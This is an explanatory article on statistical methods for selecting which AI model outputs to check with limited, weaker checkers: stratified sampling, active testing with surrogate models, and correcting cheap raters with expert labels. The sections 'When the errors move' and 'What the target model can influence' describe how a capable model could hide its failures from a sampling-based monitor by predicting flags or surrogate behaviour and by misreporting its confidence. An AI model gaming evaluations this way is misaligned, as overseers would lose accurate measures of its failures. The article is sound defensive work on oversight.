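# Choosing which model outputs to check when the checker is weaker than the model

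## The problem of a limited checker and many outputs

Selective checking is the practice of judging an AI model by a small part of what it produces. A language model that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks on a computer produces far more than its developers can read. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats reading everything as impractical for large collections and recommends sampling. Someone then has to decide which outputs to read. Accountants, election officials and tax authorities faced that decision long before language models existed, and survey statisticians worked out much of the method. With AI, the model may also be better at the task than the checker, who can then miss a mistake even when reading the output that contains it.

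The target model is the model being evaluated, and the pool is the full set of its outputs (or of the test inputs that would produce them). A checker is a person, a program or another model that looks at one output and returns a verdict, or label. Each label takes resources to produce, and the budget is the amount the evaluator has available. The ground truth is the correct verdict, which may differ from the checker's. The selection signal is the quantity the evaluator uses to choose which outputs to check, such as a model's uncertainty or the money at stake.

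### Too few checks, and wrong verdicts

A checker can be weak because it can check only a few outputs, or because its verdicts are wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, dealt mainly with the first problem. In its example, the user of a cleaning robot could judge the robot's work accurately after a few hours of close inspection, but can't spend those hours on every training example. The user relies instead on signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and the research problem is to make the most of a few thorough inspections.

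*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. Its experiment shows the effects of both lack of knowledge and lack of time. One group of participants answered exam questions that often needed specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, four of the five people on each task scored 57% on the exam and 49% on the reading questions (the researchers left out the fifth, who did far better). More time would fix the reading score, but it would do little for someone who has never studied the subject of the exam. Talking to an unreliable chat assistant raised participants' scores by up to 36 points, to about 10 points above the assistant alone,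 so a weak checker can improve with help from a model it has no reason to trust.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method that trains models on people's ratings, makes the same distinction. It lists mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and people's inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental. An independent second check will often catch an error that was missed through inattention, but a checker that lacks the necessary knowledge will pass the same mistake every time.

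Using another language model as the checker makes it possible to label more outputs, but the verdicts may be no more reliable. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model grading a single-answer question without the answer key must in effect solve the question itself, and so can grade only about as well as it can answer. Consistent with this, a model checker in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on cases where it had failed to repair a corrupted response unaided than on cases where it had succeeded. Model checkers also tend to err towards leniency. For the three best small checkers in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the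 models grow more capable, so a strong model checker may well make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

### What the checks are for

An evaluator may want to estimate how often the model fails, find its failures so that somebody can fix them, or discourage the model from failing. These aims call for checking different outputs.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formalizes the contrast between estimating and finding. In active search, the value of a set of labels is the number of targets it uncovers. In active surveying, it is how little variance remains in the evaluator's belief about the number of targets in the pool. With one label left, the best search picks the item most likely to be a target, while the best survey picks the item whose label should leave the least variance. An output that is almost certainly wrong is an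 excellent choice for the search but may be nearly useless for the survey, because its label adds little information.

When an evaluator searching for errors has more than one check left, starting with the output most likely to be wrong isn't always best. Suppose two outputs are either both wrong or both right, with a 30% chance of being wrong, and a third has an independent 40% chance of being wrong. An evaluator with two checks who starts with the third output expects to find 0.7 errors. Starting with one of the pair raises that to 0.88, because if that output is wrong, the second check is certain to find another error. The same applies to failures with a common cause, so a rule that always checks the most suspicious output next gives too low a priority to them.

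The US Internal Revenue Service runs random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and separate, risk-selected audits to collect it, and leaves the risk-selected results out of the estimate (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

Checking can discourage wrong outputs only if the party producing them responds to incentives, as a taxpayer, a firm or a model in training does. If that party gains *g* from a wrong output and loses *L* when caught, it does better to refrain only if the chance of detection times *L* exceeds *g*. At a 1% chance, the loss has to be more than a hundred times the gain. If an evaluator never checks some part of the pool, no penalty is large enough to deter wrong outputs there, however many failures the evaluator finds elsewhere. The standard example is taxpayers who anticipate what their auditors will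 do.

### A pool of 10,000 outputs

Take a pool of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a budget of 100 checks. For the moment the checker is always right.

Under uniform random sampling, every output has the same chance of selection, here 1 in 100. The sample contains one error on average, but about 37% of the time it contains none, since each sampled output has a 99% chance of being correct and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the pool, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws, but any single draw can be far off. The standard error, which measures the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100), or about 1.0 percentage point, which is as large as the failure rate itself.

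If an evaluator checks *n* random outputs and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, at a true rate of *p*, all *n* checks come up clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* passes roughly 3/*n*. So 100 clean checks leave open any rate up to about 3%, three times the true one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and pairs it with a question about how thorough the detection methods were. The rule bounds only the rate of failures that the checker would have recognised.

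The same arithmetic gives the number of checks needed to catch at least one error. At a 1% failure rate, it takes about 300 random checks for 95% certainty and about 460 for 99%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether researchers still understand work that AI has automated, needs only 17 audits for 99% certainty because it assumes a 25% failure rate. At lower rates, it recommends relying on risk cues. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), which used experiments on simulated documents to separate the effect of too few checks from that of a mistaken checker, found that a partial audit is least informative when a mostly correct document has a few hidden errors.

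### Putting the checks where the errors are

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests several risk cues for AI agents, including successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which might mean that the model found an unintended shortcut. If such a cue flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs and 80 of the 100 errors are among them, the other 9,000 outputs contain the remaining 20.

Using all 100 checks on flagged outputs is clearly the better way to find failures, since it can be expected to find eight errors instead of one. But the resulting 8% error rate is eight times too high as an estimate for the whole pool.

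Stratified sampling repairs this. The evaluator divides the pool into strata, groups of similar items, samples each stratum separately, multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of the pool, and adds up. If the strata receive checks in proportion to their size (10 flagged, 90 unflagged), the standard error barely moves, from 1.0 to 0.97 points. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to do better. For a fixed number of equally costly labels, the error is smallest when each stratum receives labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it:

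*m*ₕ ∝ *N*ₕ × σₕ

For a right-or-wrong verdict with failure rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That gives 0.271 for the flagged group, where the rate is 8%, and 0.047 for the unflagged group, where it is 0.22%. Multiplying each standard deviation by its group's size gives 271 and 424. The flagged group therefore gets 271/695 of the budget, about 39 checks, and the unflagged group gets the other 61. The standard error falls to 0.7 points. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many checks to match that.

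Most of the budget goes to the unflagged group, even though errors are rarest there, because it makes up nine tenths of the pool and a small error in its estimated rate changes the estimated total a lot. This allocation gives a better estimate but finds fewer failures, 3.3 on average compared with eight for the search.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same estimate by dividing each inspected result by its chance of having been selected. A flagged output had a 39 in 1,000 chance, so an error found in that group stands for about 26 outputs. An error found in the unflagged group stands for about 148. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one label. A poor allocation makes the estimate less precise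 but does not bias it. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected, so the eight errors from the flagged-only search provide no information about the other 9,000 outputs.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong on any one draw, and an evaluator draws only once. Here the estimate averages 1.0% over all draws. In 87% of them, the 61 unflagged checks find no error, and the estimate averages 0.8%. In the rest, each error found adds almost 1.5 points. Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations before anyone has labeled an output, so Liu and colleagues substitute guesses from a smaller surrogate model.

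Evaluators of AI agents already use stratified samples when they have people re-check an automated checker. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a random sample would have contained few true violations. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 verified violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide margins of error. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human reviewed only four positive, three negative and three borderline cases for each automated checker, and the researchers weighted the results back to the full population. For one checker, with a population of 300 audits, the human agreed on all ten cases, which gives perfect scores. But three negative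 cases are too few to put a tight limit on the error rate among negative verdicts. Even if 63% of those verdicts were wrong, three random draws would all be right about one time in twenty.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

Uncertainty sampling, a further rule from machine learning, has a different purpose. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) trained a program to recognise rare topics in news text. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the topic and the budget is 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no example. Their program scored every unlabelled text, selected for labelling the few whose estimated probability of belonging was closest to 0.5, retrained on the answers, and repeated the process. In a test on some 319,000 headlines, starting from three positive examples and adding four labels a round, this cut the labels needed for a given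 level of performance by as much as 500-fold. They compared it with always labelling the likeliest members of the topic, which is the same as the flagged-only search. That method suits a reader who wants relevant texts, but it tends to pick redundant examples and works worse as the classifier improves.

Uncertainty sampling belongs to active learning, the study of which labels are most useful for training a model. It could improve the flag in the pool of 10,000, but it is a poor way to measure a failure rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that the most uncertain items tend to be harder than average, which makes the model look worse than it is. Weighting removes that bias only if the evaluator draws items at random with known probabilities, whereas Lewis and Gale's procedure takes the most uncertain items. If the 15.5-point drop in *User Feedback Provides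 a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* is typical, a weak checker's verdicts are also least reliable on hard items, which uncertainty sampling tends to select.

### When the checker misses half the errors

Now suppose the checker misses half of the errors it inspects, at the same rate in both groups, and still accepts every correct output. On average, random sampling finds 0.5 errors, the flagged-only search finds four, and Neyman allocation finds 1.6. The estimated failure rate is 0.5% under both random sampling and Neyman allocation with perfect weights, and it would still be about 0.5% if the evaluator checked all 10,000 outputs. Weighting corrects for how outputs were selected, but it can't correct for missed errors, because each one is counted as zero before the weight is applied.

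Worse, the standard error shrinks, from 1.0 to 0.7 points for random sampling and from 0.7 to 0.5 for Neyman allocation, because a checker that reports fewer failures also reports less variation. The results therefore look both better and more precise to the evaluator. The rule of three also gives a looser bound, with 100 checks that find no failures now bounding the true failure rate at about 6%.

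An evaluator who knows the checker's error rates can undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write θ for the true share of correct outputs, *q*₁ for the chance that the checker accepts a correct output and *q*₀ for the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share of outputs it accepts is then, on average,

E[*p̂*] = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

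In the example, *q*₁ = 1, *q*₀ = 0.5 and θ = 0.99, so the checker accepts 99.5% of outputs. Solving for θ gives the 1978 Rogan–Gladen correction, (*p̂* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), which recovers 99%. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the standard error, to 1.4 percentage points for random sampling.

The correction depends on *q*₀, which someone has to measure on outputs whose ground truth is known. Estimating it with a standard error of ten percentage points takes about 25 outputs known to be wrong. At a 1% failure rate, finding 25 wrong outputs by random sampling takes about 2,500 accurate verdicts from someone better than the checker, which is 25 times the whole budget. If such an expert is available, an evaluator can divide the money between a cheap weak rater and an expensive strong one. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this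 setting. Without such an expert, the correction can't be made because *q*₀ can't be measured.

Error rates measured on one target model also can't safely be reused for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports the denominator *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On a set of biology questions, the same checker, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on the answers of one small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 0.09 on those of another (Gemma 3 12B), which was too low to distinguish from zero. Reusing one model's error rates for the other on those questions could produce a confident comparison in the wrong direction. An evaluator who applies error rates measured on last year's model to this year's may make the same mistake.

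### When the errors move

If the checker is perfect again but the 80 flagged errors move into the unflagged group, the flag still marks 1,000 outputs, all of them now correct. The evaluator does not know this and keeps the old allocation.

| Selection rule | Errors found, original pool | Errors found, checker misses half | Errors found, errors moved | Standard error of the estimate, before and after the move |
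|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random, 100 checks | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 points |
| Flagged outputs only | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 | no estimate for the pool |
| Neyman, 39 flagged and 61 unflagged | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 → 1.2 points |

Random sampling does as well as before, since it never used the flag. The search now finds no errors in its 100 checks, which someone could easily mistake for an improvement in the model. Neyman allocation still gives an unbiased estimate because every output had some chance of selection, but the estimate is now noisier than with random sampling, and in half of all draws the method finds no errors.

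Errors can move without any attempt to hide them, as when developers retrain the target model or users bring it new tasks, and a flag tuned to last year's failures becomes less useful. They can also move because the target model affects the flag. The model can't influence a random number generator that the evaluator runs, so to hide errors from a random sample it would have to fool the checker itself. But a program that scans outputs for odd patterns works on text that the target model wrote, and a flag based on the model's stated confidence uses a signal that the model supplies directly. A model able to predict what draws a flag could, in principle, fail only where its outputs look unremarkable. The evaluator would then find only as many errors as the table gives under "errors moved", without knowing that anything had changed. Before relying on a signal to raise the expected number of errors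 found from one to eight, an evaluator needs to know who produces the signal and whether the target model can change it.

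## Active testing guided by a smaller model

Active testing estimates a model's average error from a few labels, using a second model, called the surrogate, to choose which outputs to label. The surrogate is often smaller and cheaper to run than the model being tested. Like the flag in the pool of 10,000 outputs, it guides the choice of outputs, but it gives each one its own probability of being labeled instead of sorting them into two groups. Researchers at Oxford developed the method in 2021 for image classifiers and other small models, and since 2025 several teams have adapted it to language models.

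### Drawing items by their expected loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. With a right-or-wrong verdict, the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, so the average loss is the failure rate. Many experiments instead use the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the target assigned to the correct answer. The log loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

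The procedure of Kossen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The target *f* answers all *N* inputs in the pool.
2. For each input *x*, the surrogate gives a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible correct answer *y*.
3. The evaluator computes the loss that the target would have on average if the surrogate's probabilities were right: *a*(*x*) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) × ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), summed over the possible answers.
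4. The evaluator draws one unlabelled item at random, with probability proportional to *a*(*x*).
5. The checker labels it, and the evaluator records the target's actual loss. If computing time allows, the evaluator also retrains the surrogate on the new label.
6. After *M* labels, the evaluator takes a weighted average of the recorded losses.

The quantity *a* is the acquisition function. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the target's answer is wrong. With the log loss, it is the expected loss under the surrogate's probabilities, which is large where the two models disagree or where both are unsure. Suppose the target gives "positive" a probability of 90%. If the surrogate also gives it 90%, the expected loss is 0.33. If the surrogate gives it 50%, the expected loss is 1.20, and the evaluator is almost four times as likely to draw the item.

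The weighted average in the last step is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE ("risk" is the statistical term for average loss):

*R̂* = (1/*M*) Σ *v*ₘ ℓₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) *q*ₘ) − 1)

Here ℓₘ is the loss of the *m*-th item drawn and *q*ₘ is the evaluator's probability of drawing it. The formula uses inverse-probability weighting, adapted to a pool that shrinks with each draw. If all remaining items are equally likely to be drawn each time, every weight is 1. With 10,000 items and 100 labels, an equal chance on the first draw is 1 in 10,000. The first item drawn gets a weight of 9.9 if its probability was a tenth of that, and 0.2 if its probability was five times that.

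If an evaluator already knew every item's loss and drew items in proportion to it, a single label would give the exact average, because the weight would cancel the loss. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this by giving the method the true losses. In practice, the gain depends on how closely the surrogate's expected losses follow the real ones. A poor surrogate, like a poor allocation of labels between strata, adds noise but not bias, and the result can be noisier than random sampling. Evaluators set a minimum probability so that every item can be drawn, which also limits the weights.

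On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two standard image datasets, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on the harder CIFAR-100 it needed about half as many. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the target as its own surrogate, although this takes the least computation. The surrogate's predictions then always match the target's, so the acquisition function measures only the target's uncertainty, and the evaluator rarely draws items that the target gets wrong with high confidence. For one neural network trained on 250 images, this did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, which takes less computation and makes different mistakes. A group of five small networks was also a better surrogate than one larger network.

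### When the surrogate also supplies the labels

The same researchers proposed a second approach in *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022). Instead of averaging the losses of the labelled items, the evaluator averages the surrogate's expected losses over the whole pool:

*R̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *a*(*x*ᵢ)

The checker's labels now affect the estimate only by improving the surrogate. This can work well with very few labels, because every item in the pool contributes to the estimate. But if the surrogate gives high probability to the same wrong answers as the target, the estimate counts those answers as nearly correct, and nothing outside the surrogate corrects it. If the evaluator never retrains the surrogate, the estimate is the same after 400 labels as after none.

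*CELEUS* (2026) combines the two approaches. It fills in predicted losses for unlabelled items, then makes the estimate unbiased again by correcting the total with the difference between true and predicted loss on each newly drawn item, divided by that item's chance of selection. The method needed 54–62% fewer labelled items than the comparison methods to reach the same precision. Surrogates with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved its efficiency by 10–23% in tests of much larger models, including some with 67 to 72 billion. Its confidence intervals stay valid even if the evaluator checks them after every label and stops once they are narrow enough.

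### From image classifiers to language models

Retraining a language model after every label would cost more than it saved in labelling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by putting 50 labelled examples (five for one task with long questions) in the surrogate's prompt and leaving the surrogate unchanged after that. They also tried surrogates much smaller than the target.

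The target models were Llama 2 7B and 70B (7 and 70 billion parameters), each with and without examples in the prompt, and later Gemma 3 4B. Four of the five tasks were simple classifications: whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), whether financial news is good, bad or neutral (FPB), and whether a forum post contains hate speech (HS). The fifth, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On the first four tasks, with the two Llama surrogates and up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% across all settings. Because squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, active testing would need about a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

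The 7B surrogate also worked for the 70B target, but how well it worked depended a lot on the target. The table shows the squared error after 400 labels as a percentage of the error from random sampling, so values above 100 are worse than random.

| Task | 70B without examples, 7B surrogate | 70B with examples, 7B surrogate | 70B with examples, Gemma 3 4B surrogate | 70B with examples, itself as surrogate |
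|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 43 | 65 | 60 | 56 |
| SST-2 | 39 | 94 | 133 | 343 |
| Subj | 49 | 103 | 83 | 76 |
| HS | 50 | 104 | 96 | 103 |
| MMLU | 128 | 130 | 103 | 140 |

The first column has the largest gains, but there the larger model was worse at the task. Without examples, the 70B model classified only 26% of the financial sentences correctly, whereas the 7B surrogate, which had examples, got 91%. The surrogate was more accurate than the target on all four classification tasks in that column. On MMLU it was less accurate (42% against 61%), and active testing did worse than random sampling. Once the 70B model had examples too, it was the more accurate of the two on every task, and after 400 labels the 7B surrogate helped clearly only on financial news. (With 50 labels it also cut the error on film reviews by about a third.)

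Berrada and colleagues describe the MMLU results as a graceful failure, because active testing with a weak surrogate stays close to random sampling. That description is fair, since a squared error 30% above that of random sampling means a typical error only about 14% larger. Gemma 3 4B, from a different family, was a better surrogate there than the 7B Llama. But these results give little reason to expect a large saving when the target is better at the task than its surrogate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) cites similar evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who studied methods that predict a model's full score from selected items. None of the methods consistently beat the average of a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the models used to fit the predictor.

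The standard procedure also requires the target to answer every item in the pool before the evaluator draws any, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Berrada and colleagues therefore tried drawing items by the surrogate's own uncertainty, treating its predictions as if they were the target's, so the target had to answer only the items drawn. This worked well with the 7B surrogate and the 70B target with examples. Another advantage is that the target's answers no longer affect the selection.

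### Wrong labels in the film reviews

The worst result in the table came from using the 70B model as its own surrogate on film reviews, which gave more than three times the squared error of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues examined the reviews with the highest log loss and found that 75% of the 45 with a loss above 5 were mislabelled, as were 67% of the 136 with a loss above 3. Removing the 45 from the pool reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it.

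The formulas show how a few wrong labels can do so much damage. The target and the surrogate were the same model with the same examples, so the evaluator was more likely to draw reviews the model was unsure about. A loss above 5 means the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. The model's expected loss on such a review was therefore at most 0.04, less than a hundredth of its loss under the recorded label. The evaluator would seldom draw that review and would give it a large weight when it did.

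The researchers had set the minimum chance at a tenth of the uniform chance, which caps the weight at about ten. A review with a loss of 5 and a weight of ten adds 0.5 to an estimate based on 100 labels, although the model's true average loss was only 0.18. Under random sampling, the same review would add 0.05. Most samples would contain none of the 45 reviews and come out too low, because these reviews make up less than half a percent of the pool but at least 12% of the total loss. Adding labels reduced the error less than it did under random sampling. The squared error was 1.1 times as large as random sampling's with 50 labels and 3.4 times as large with 400.

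The 7B surrogate avoided the failure because it was a different model from the target and could disagree with it. If it gave the recorded label even a 10% chance, the expected loss on that review would be about 0.5, over ten times higher. The evaluator would then draw the review more often and give it a smaller weight. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality, the correlation between its expected losses and the actual losses, would not have predicted this. On the film reviews, the correlation was slightly higher for the 70B surrogate (0.29) than for the 7B surrogate (0.22). The correlation reflects the whole pool, but the noise in the estimate depends on a few items with large losses and tiny chances of selection.

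Active testing can therefore magnify a checker's mistakes. A wrong verdict counts once under random sampling but can count up to ten times under LURE. This happens when the checker wrongly rejects an answer that the surrogate gave high probability. When the checker accepts a wrong answer, the recorded loss is nearly zero, so the failure stays hidden whatever weight it is given.

Filtering is a poor remedy. It requires a label for every item, which an evaluator with a limited budget doesn't have. It also removes genuine failures that an evaluator would want to know about, since about 45 of the 136 reviews were not mislabelled, and on those the model was confident and apparently wrong. Even when the method works, it estimates the score measured against the faulty labels. The "true" loss in the experiment came from a separate set of reviews with the same kind of labels, so an accurate estimate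 still counts correct answers as errors wherever the labels are wrong.

A different acquisition function might help. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) draws items in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. A review with a 0.7% chance of a loss of 5 then scores about 0.4 instead of 0.04, while a review on which the model is evenly split scores 0.7 under both rules. The evaluator would therefore draw confident mistakes much more often. But this function doesn't make a poor surrogate useful. On two image datasets, random sampling still beat LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the real losses poorly.

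An evaluator who tests a model once would also like a warning if the estimate is unreliable. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses from a single run to estimate its error, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. But resampling can only reuse observed losses, so it gives no warning when a run happens to miss all the heavily weighted reviews.

### Sorting questions by the meaning of the answers

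All of those tasks had a fixed set of short answers. Language models mostly write longer text, and Liu and colleagues found that LURE did not carry over to it. They first measured the surrogate's uncertainty on each token (a word or part of a word) and averaged it over the answer. Selecting items by this average did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They give two reasons. A model that could phrase an answer in several ways looks uncertain even when all the phrasings mean the same thing. Modern models are also overconfident, so the scores fall in a narrow range and barely distinguish one item from another.

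Semantic entropy fixes the first problem. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If *p*(*c*) is the share of probability in group *c*, then

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have a semantic entropy of 0, however they are worded, and a seven-to-three split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.61. Every question in these experiments had a definite answer that a program could extract, so grouping answers by meaning only required counting identical ones.

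LURE with semantic entropy still failed to beat random sampling. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights caused the failure. When the surrogate answers a question consistently but the question is hard for the target, the evaluator rarely samples it and gives it a large weight when it does. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty doesn't remove these mismatches between the surrogate and the target.

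They therefore use semantic entropy only to form strata. Questions on which all ten answers agree make up one stratum, and the rest go into four equal groups by increasing entropy. Within a stratum the evaluator draws at random, so all its questions carry the same weight. The number of labels per stratum follows an approximate version of Neyman allocation:

*m*ₕ ∝ *N*ₕ × (√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) + 0.75)

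Here *N*ₕ is the size of the stratum. The surrogate's self-consistency on a question is the share of its ten answers that fall in the largest group. The average over the stratum, *p*ₕ, serves as a proxy for the target's accuracy. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be drawn as any other, whereas the minimum in the film-review experiment allowed differences of more than tenfold. The method therefore stays close to random sampling, which limits both its gains and its losses.

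The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision. The first three benchmarks test academic and scientific knowledge, and MMBench consists of questions about images.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Random sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
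| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3 VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The savings average 22.9%. For GPT-5.4, experts had to grade 22 questions instead of 30, from a pool of only 198. Thirty labels are also very few for an accuracy estimate. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a random sample of 30 has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the 22 selected questions only match that precision. The surrogates in the Qwen pairs were about half the size of their targets, a much smaller gap than between the two Llama models.

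A better allocation of labels among the strata would add very little. On MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target, the method's mean squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's. The ideal allocation, which uses the target's actual standard deviation in each stratum, averaged 82.8%. That gap is too small to mean much, because with 100 labels the method beat the ideal allocation by five points, which, apart from rounding, can only happen by chance. Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size gave 91.4%, so the method's allocation does help. To get much below 83%, an evaluator would need strata that better separate the target's right and wrong answers, which requires a surrogate whose uncertainty better predicts where the target fails.

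### What the target model can influence

Liu and colleagues' method takes its signal only from the surrogate, as does the version of Berrada and colleagues' method that needs no target predictions. The target's outputs therefore cannot change which items the evaluator draws, but where the target fails can still affect the result. If the surrogate is a public model, a capable target might predict which questions the surrogate answers consistently and fail only on those.

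Suppose all 100 errors in the pool of 10,000 outputs are among the items with the minimum chance of selection, a tenth of the uniform chance. An evaluator using LURE with 100 labels would then find no errors in about nine runs out of ten and report a failure rate of 0%. In most of the remaining runs, the estimate would be about 10%. The estimates would still average 1%, but the standard error would rise from 1.0 percentage point under random sampling to about 3.2. Under Liu and colleagues' allocation, every item has at least 0.6 times the uniform chance of selection, so the standard error would rise to at most 1.3 points. An evaluator who suspects that the target can predict the surrogate has good reason to choose this flatter allocation despite its smaller savings.

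Models of the same family may also be confidently wrong on the same questions without intending to hide anything. The film reviews are the extreme case, since the surrogate and the target were identical.

The target has more influence over which items are selected when the signal uses its own outputs. In the original method with right-or-wrong verdicts, an item's chance of selection depends on the probability the surrogate assigns to the target's answer being wrong. The target can therefore keep a wrong answer out of the sample only by giving one to which the surrogate also assigns high probability. With log loss, the target can also draw labels away from its mistakes by reporting low confidence on questions it answers correctly, because low confidence raises the expected loss.

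If the target is its own surrogate, so that its own uncertainty guides which answers are checked, high confidence is enough to keep a wrong answer out of most samples. Ordinary overconfidence can make that uncertainty useless as a guide. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) selected science and medical questions by the uncertainty of the target, Llama 3.1 8B. Across three sets of questions, the estimation error was nearly twice that of random sampling.

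A misleading signal does less harm when the evaluator samples at random with known probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the target's stated confidence only to form strata, then samples at random within each, so false confidence can reduce precision but doesn't bias the estimate. Methods that choose items by a fixed rule can produce biased estimates, and a larger budget may not help. In an experiment on people's ratings of chatbot answers, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* oversampled rejected answers about twofold without weighting to correct for it, and the bias persisted as the sample grew.

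*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) relies most heavily on the target. It groups questions by the target's internal activations, samples more from groups where the results vary most, and within each group chooses the question that brings the sample's confidence scores closest to those of the whole group. The method was the most accurate in 26 of 32 settings, though none of the five competing methods was plain random sampling. It did less well in some settings on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Huang and colleagues suggest that the activations may not have captured truthfulness, or that the target's confidence may have misled the selection because it did not match truthfulness. Because the last step picks a particular question instead of drawing one at random, misleading confidence can bias the estimate.

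## Dividing checks between a cheap rater and an expert

In active testing, the surrogate mostly helps choose which outputs to label. A cheap model can also judge the outputs itself, and the evaluator can then pay for a smaller number of expert verdicts to correct the model's. The cheap model is the weak rater and the expert is the strong rater, usually a person but sometimes a larger model. The evaluator has to decide how many outputs the strong rater should see, and which ones.

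### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference is a standard way to combine scores from a cheap rater and an expert. The cheap rater scores every output, and the expert scores a small random sample of them. The evaluator measures the difference between the two raters' averages on that sample, then corrects the cheap rater's average over all outputs by that amount.

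Suppose a weak rater accepts 93% of a pool of 10,000 outputs. An expert checks a random sample of 200 and accepts 180, while the weak rater accepted 190 of the same 200. The weak rater's acceptance rate was five percentage points too high on the sample, and subtracting five points from 93% gives an estimate of 88% for the pool. The expert's verdicts alone would have given 90%, which is higher because the weak rater accepted a larger share of the sample (95%) than of the pool (93%).

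This estimate is unbiased however poor the weak rater is. Its variance is

Var(*G*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *G*)/*n*

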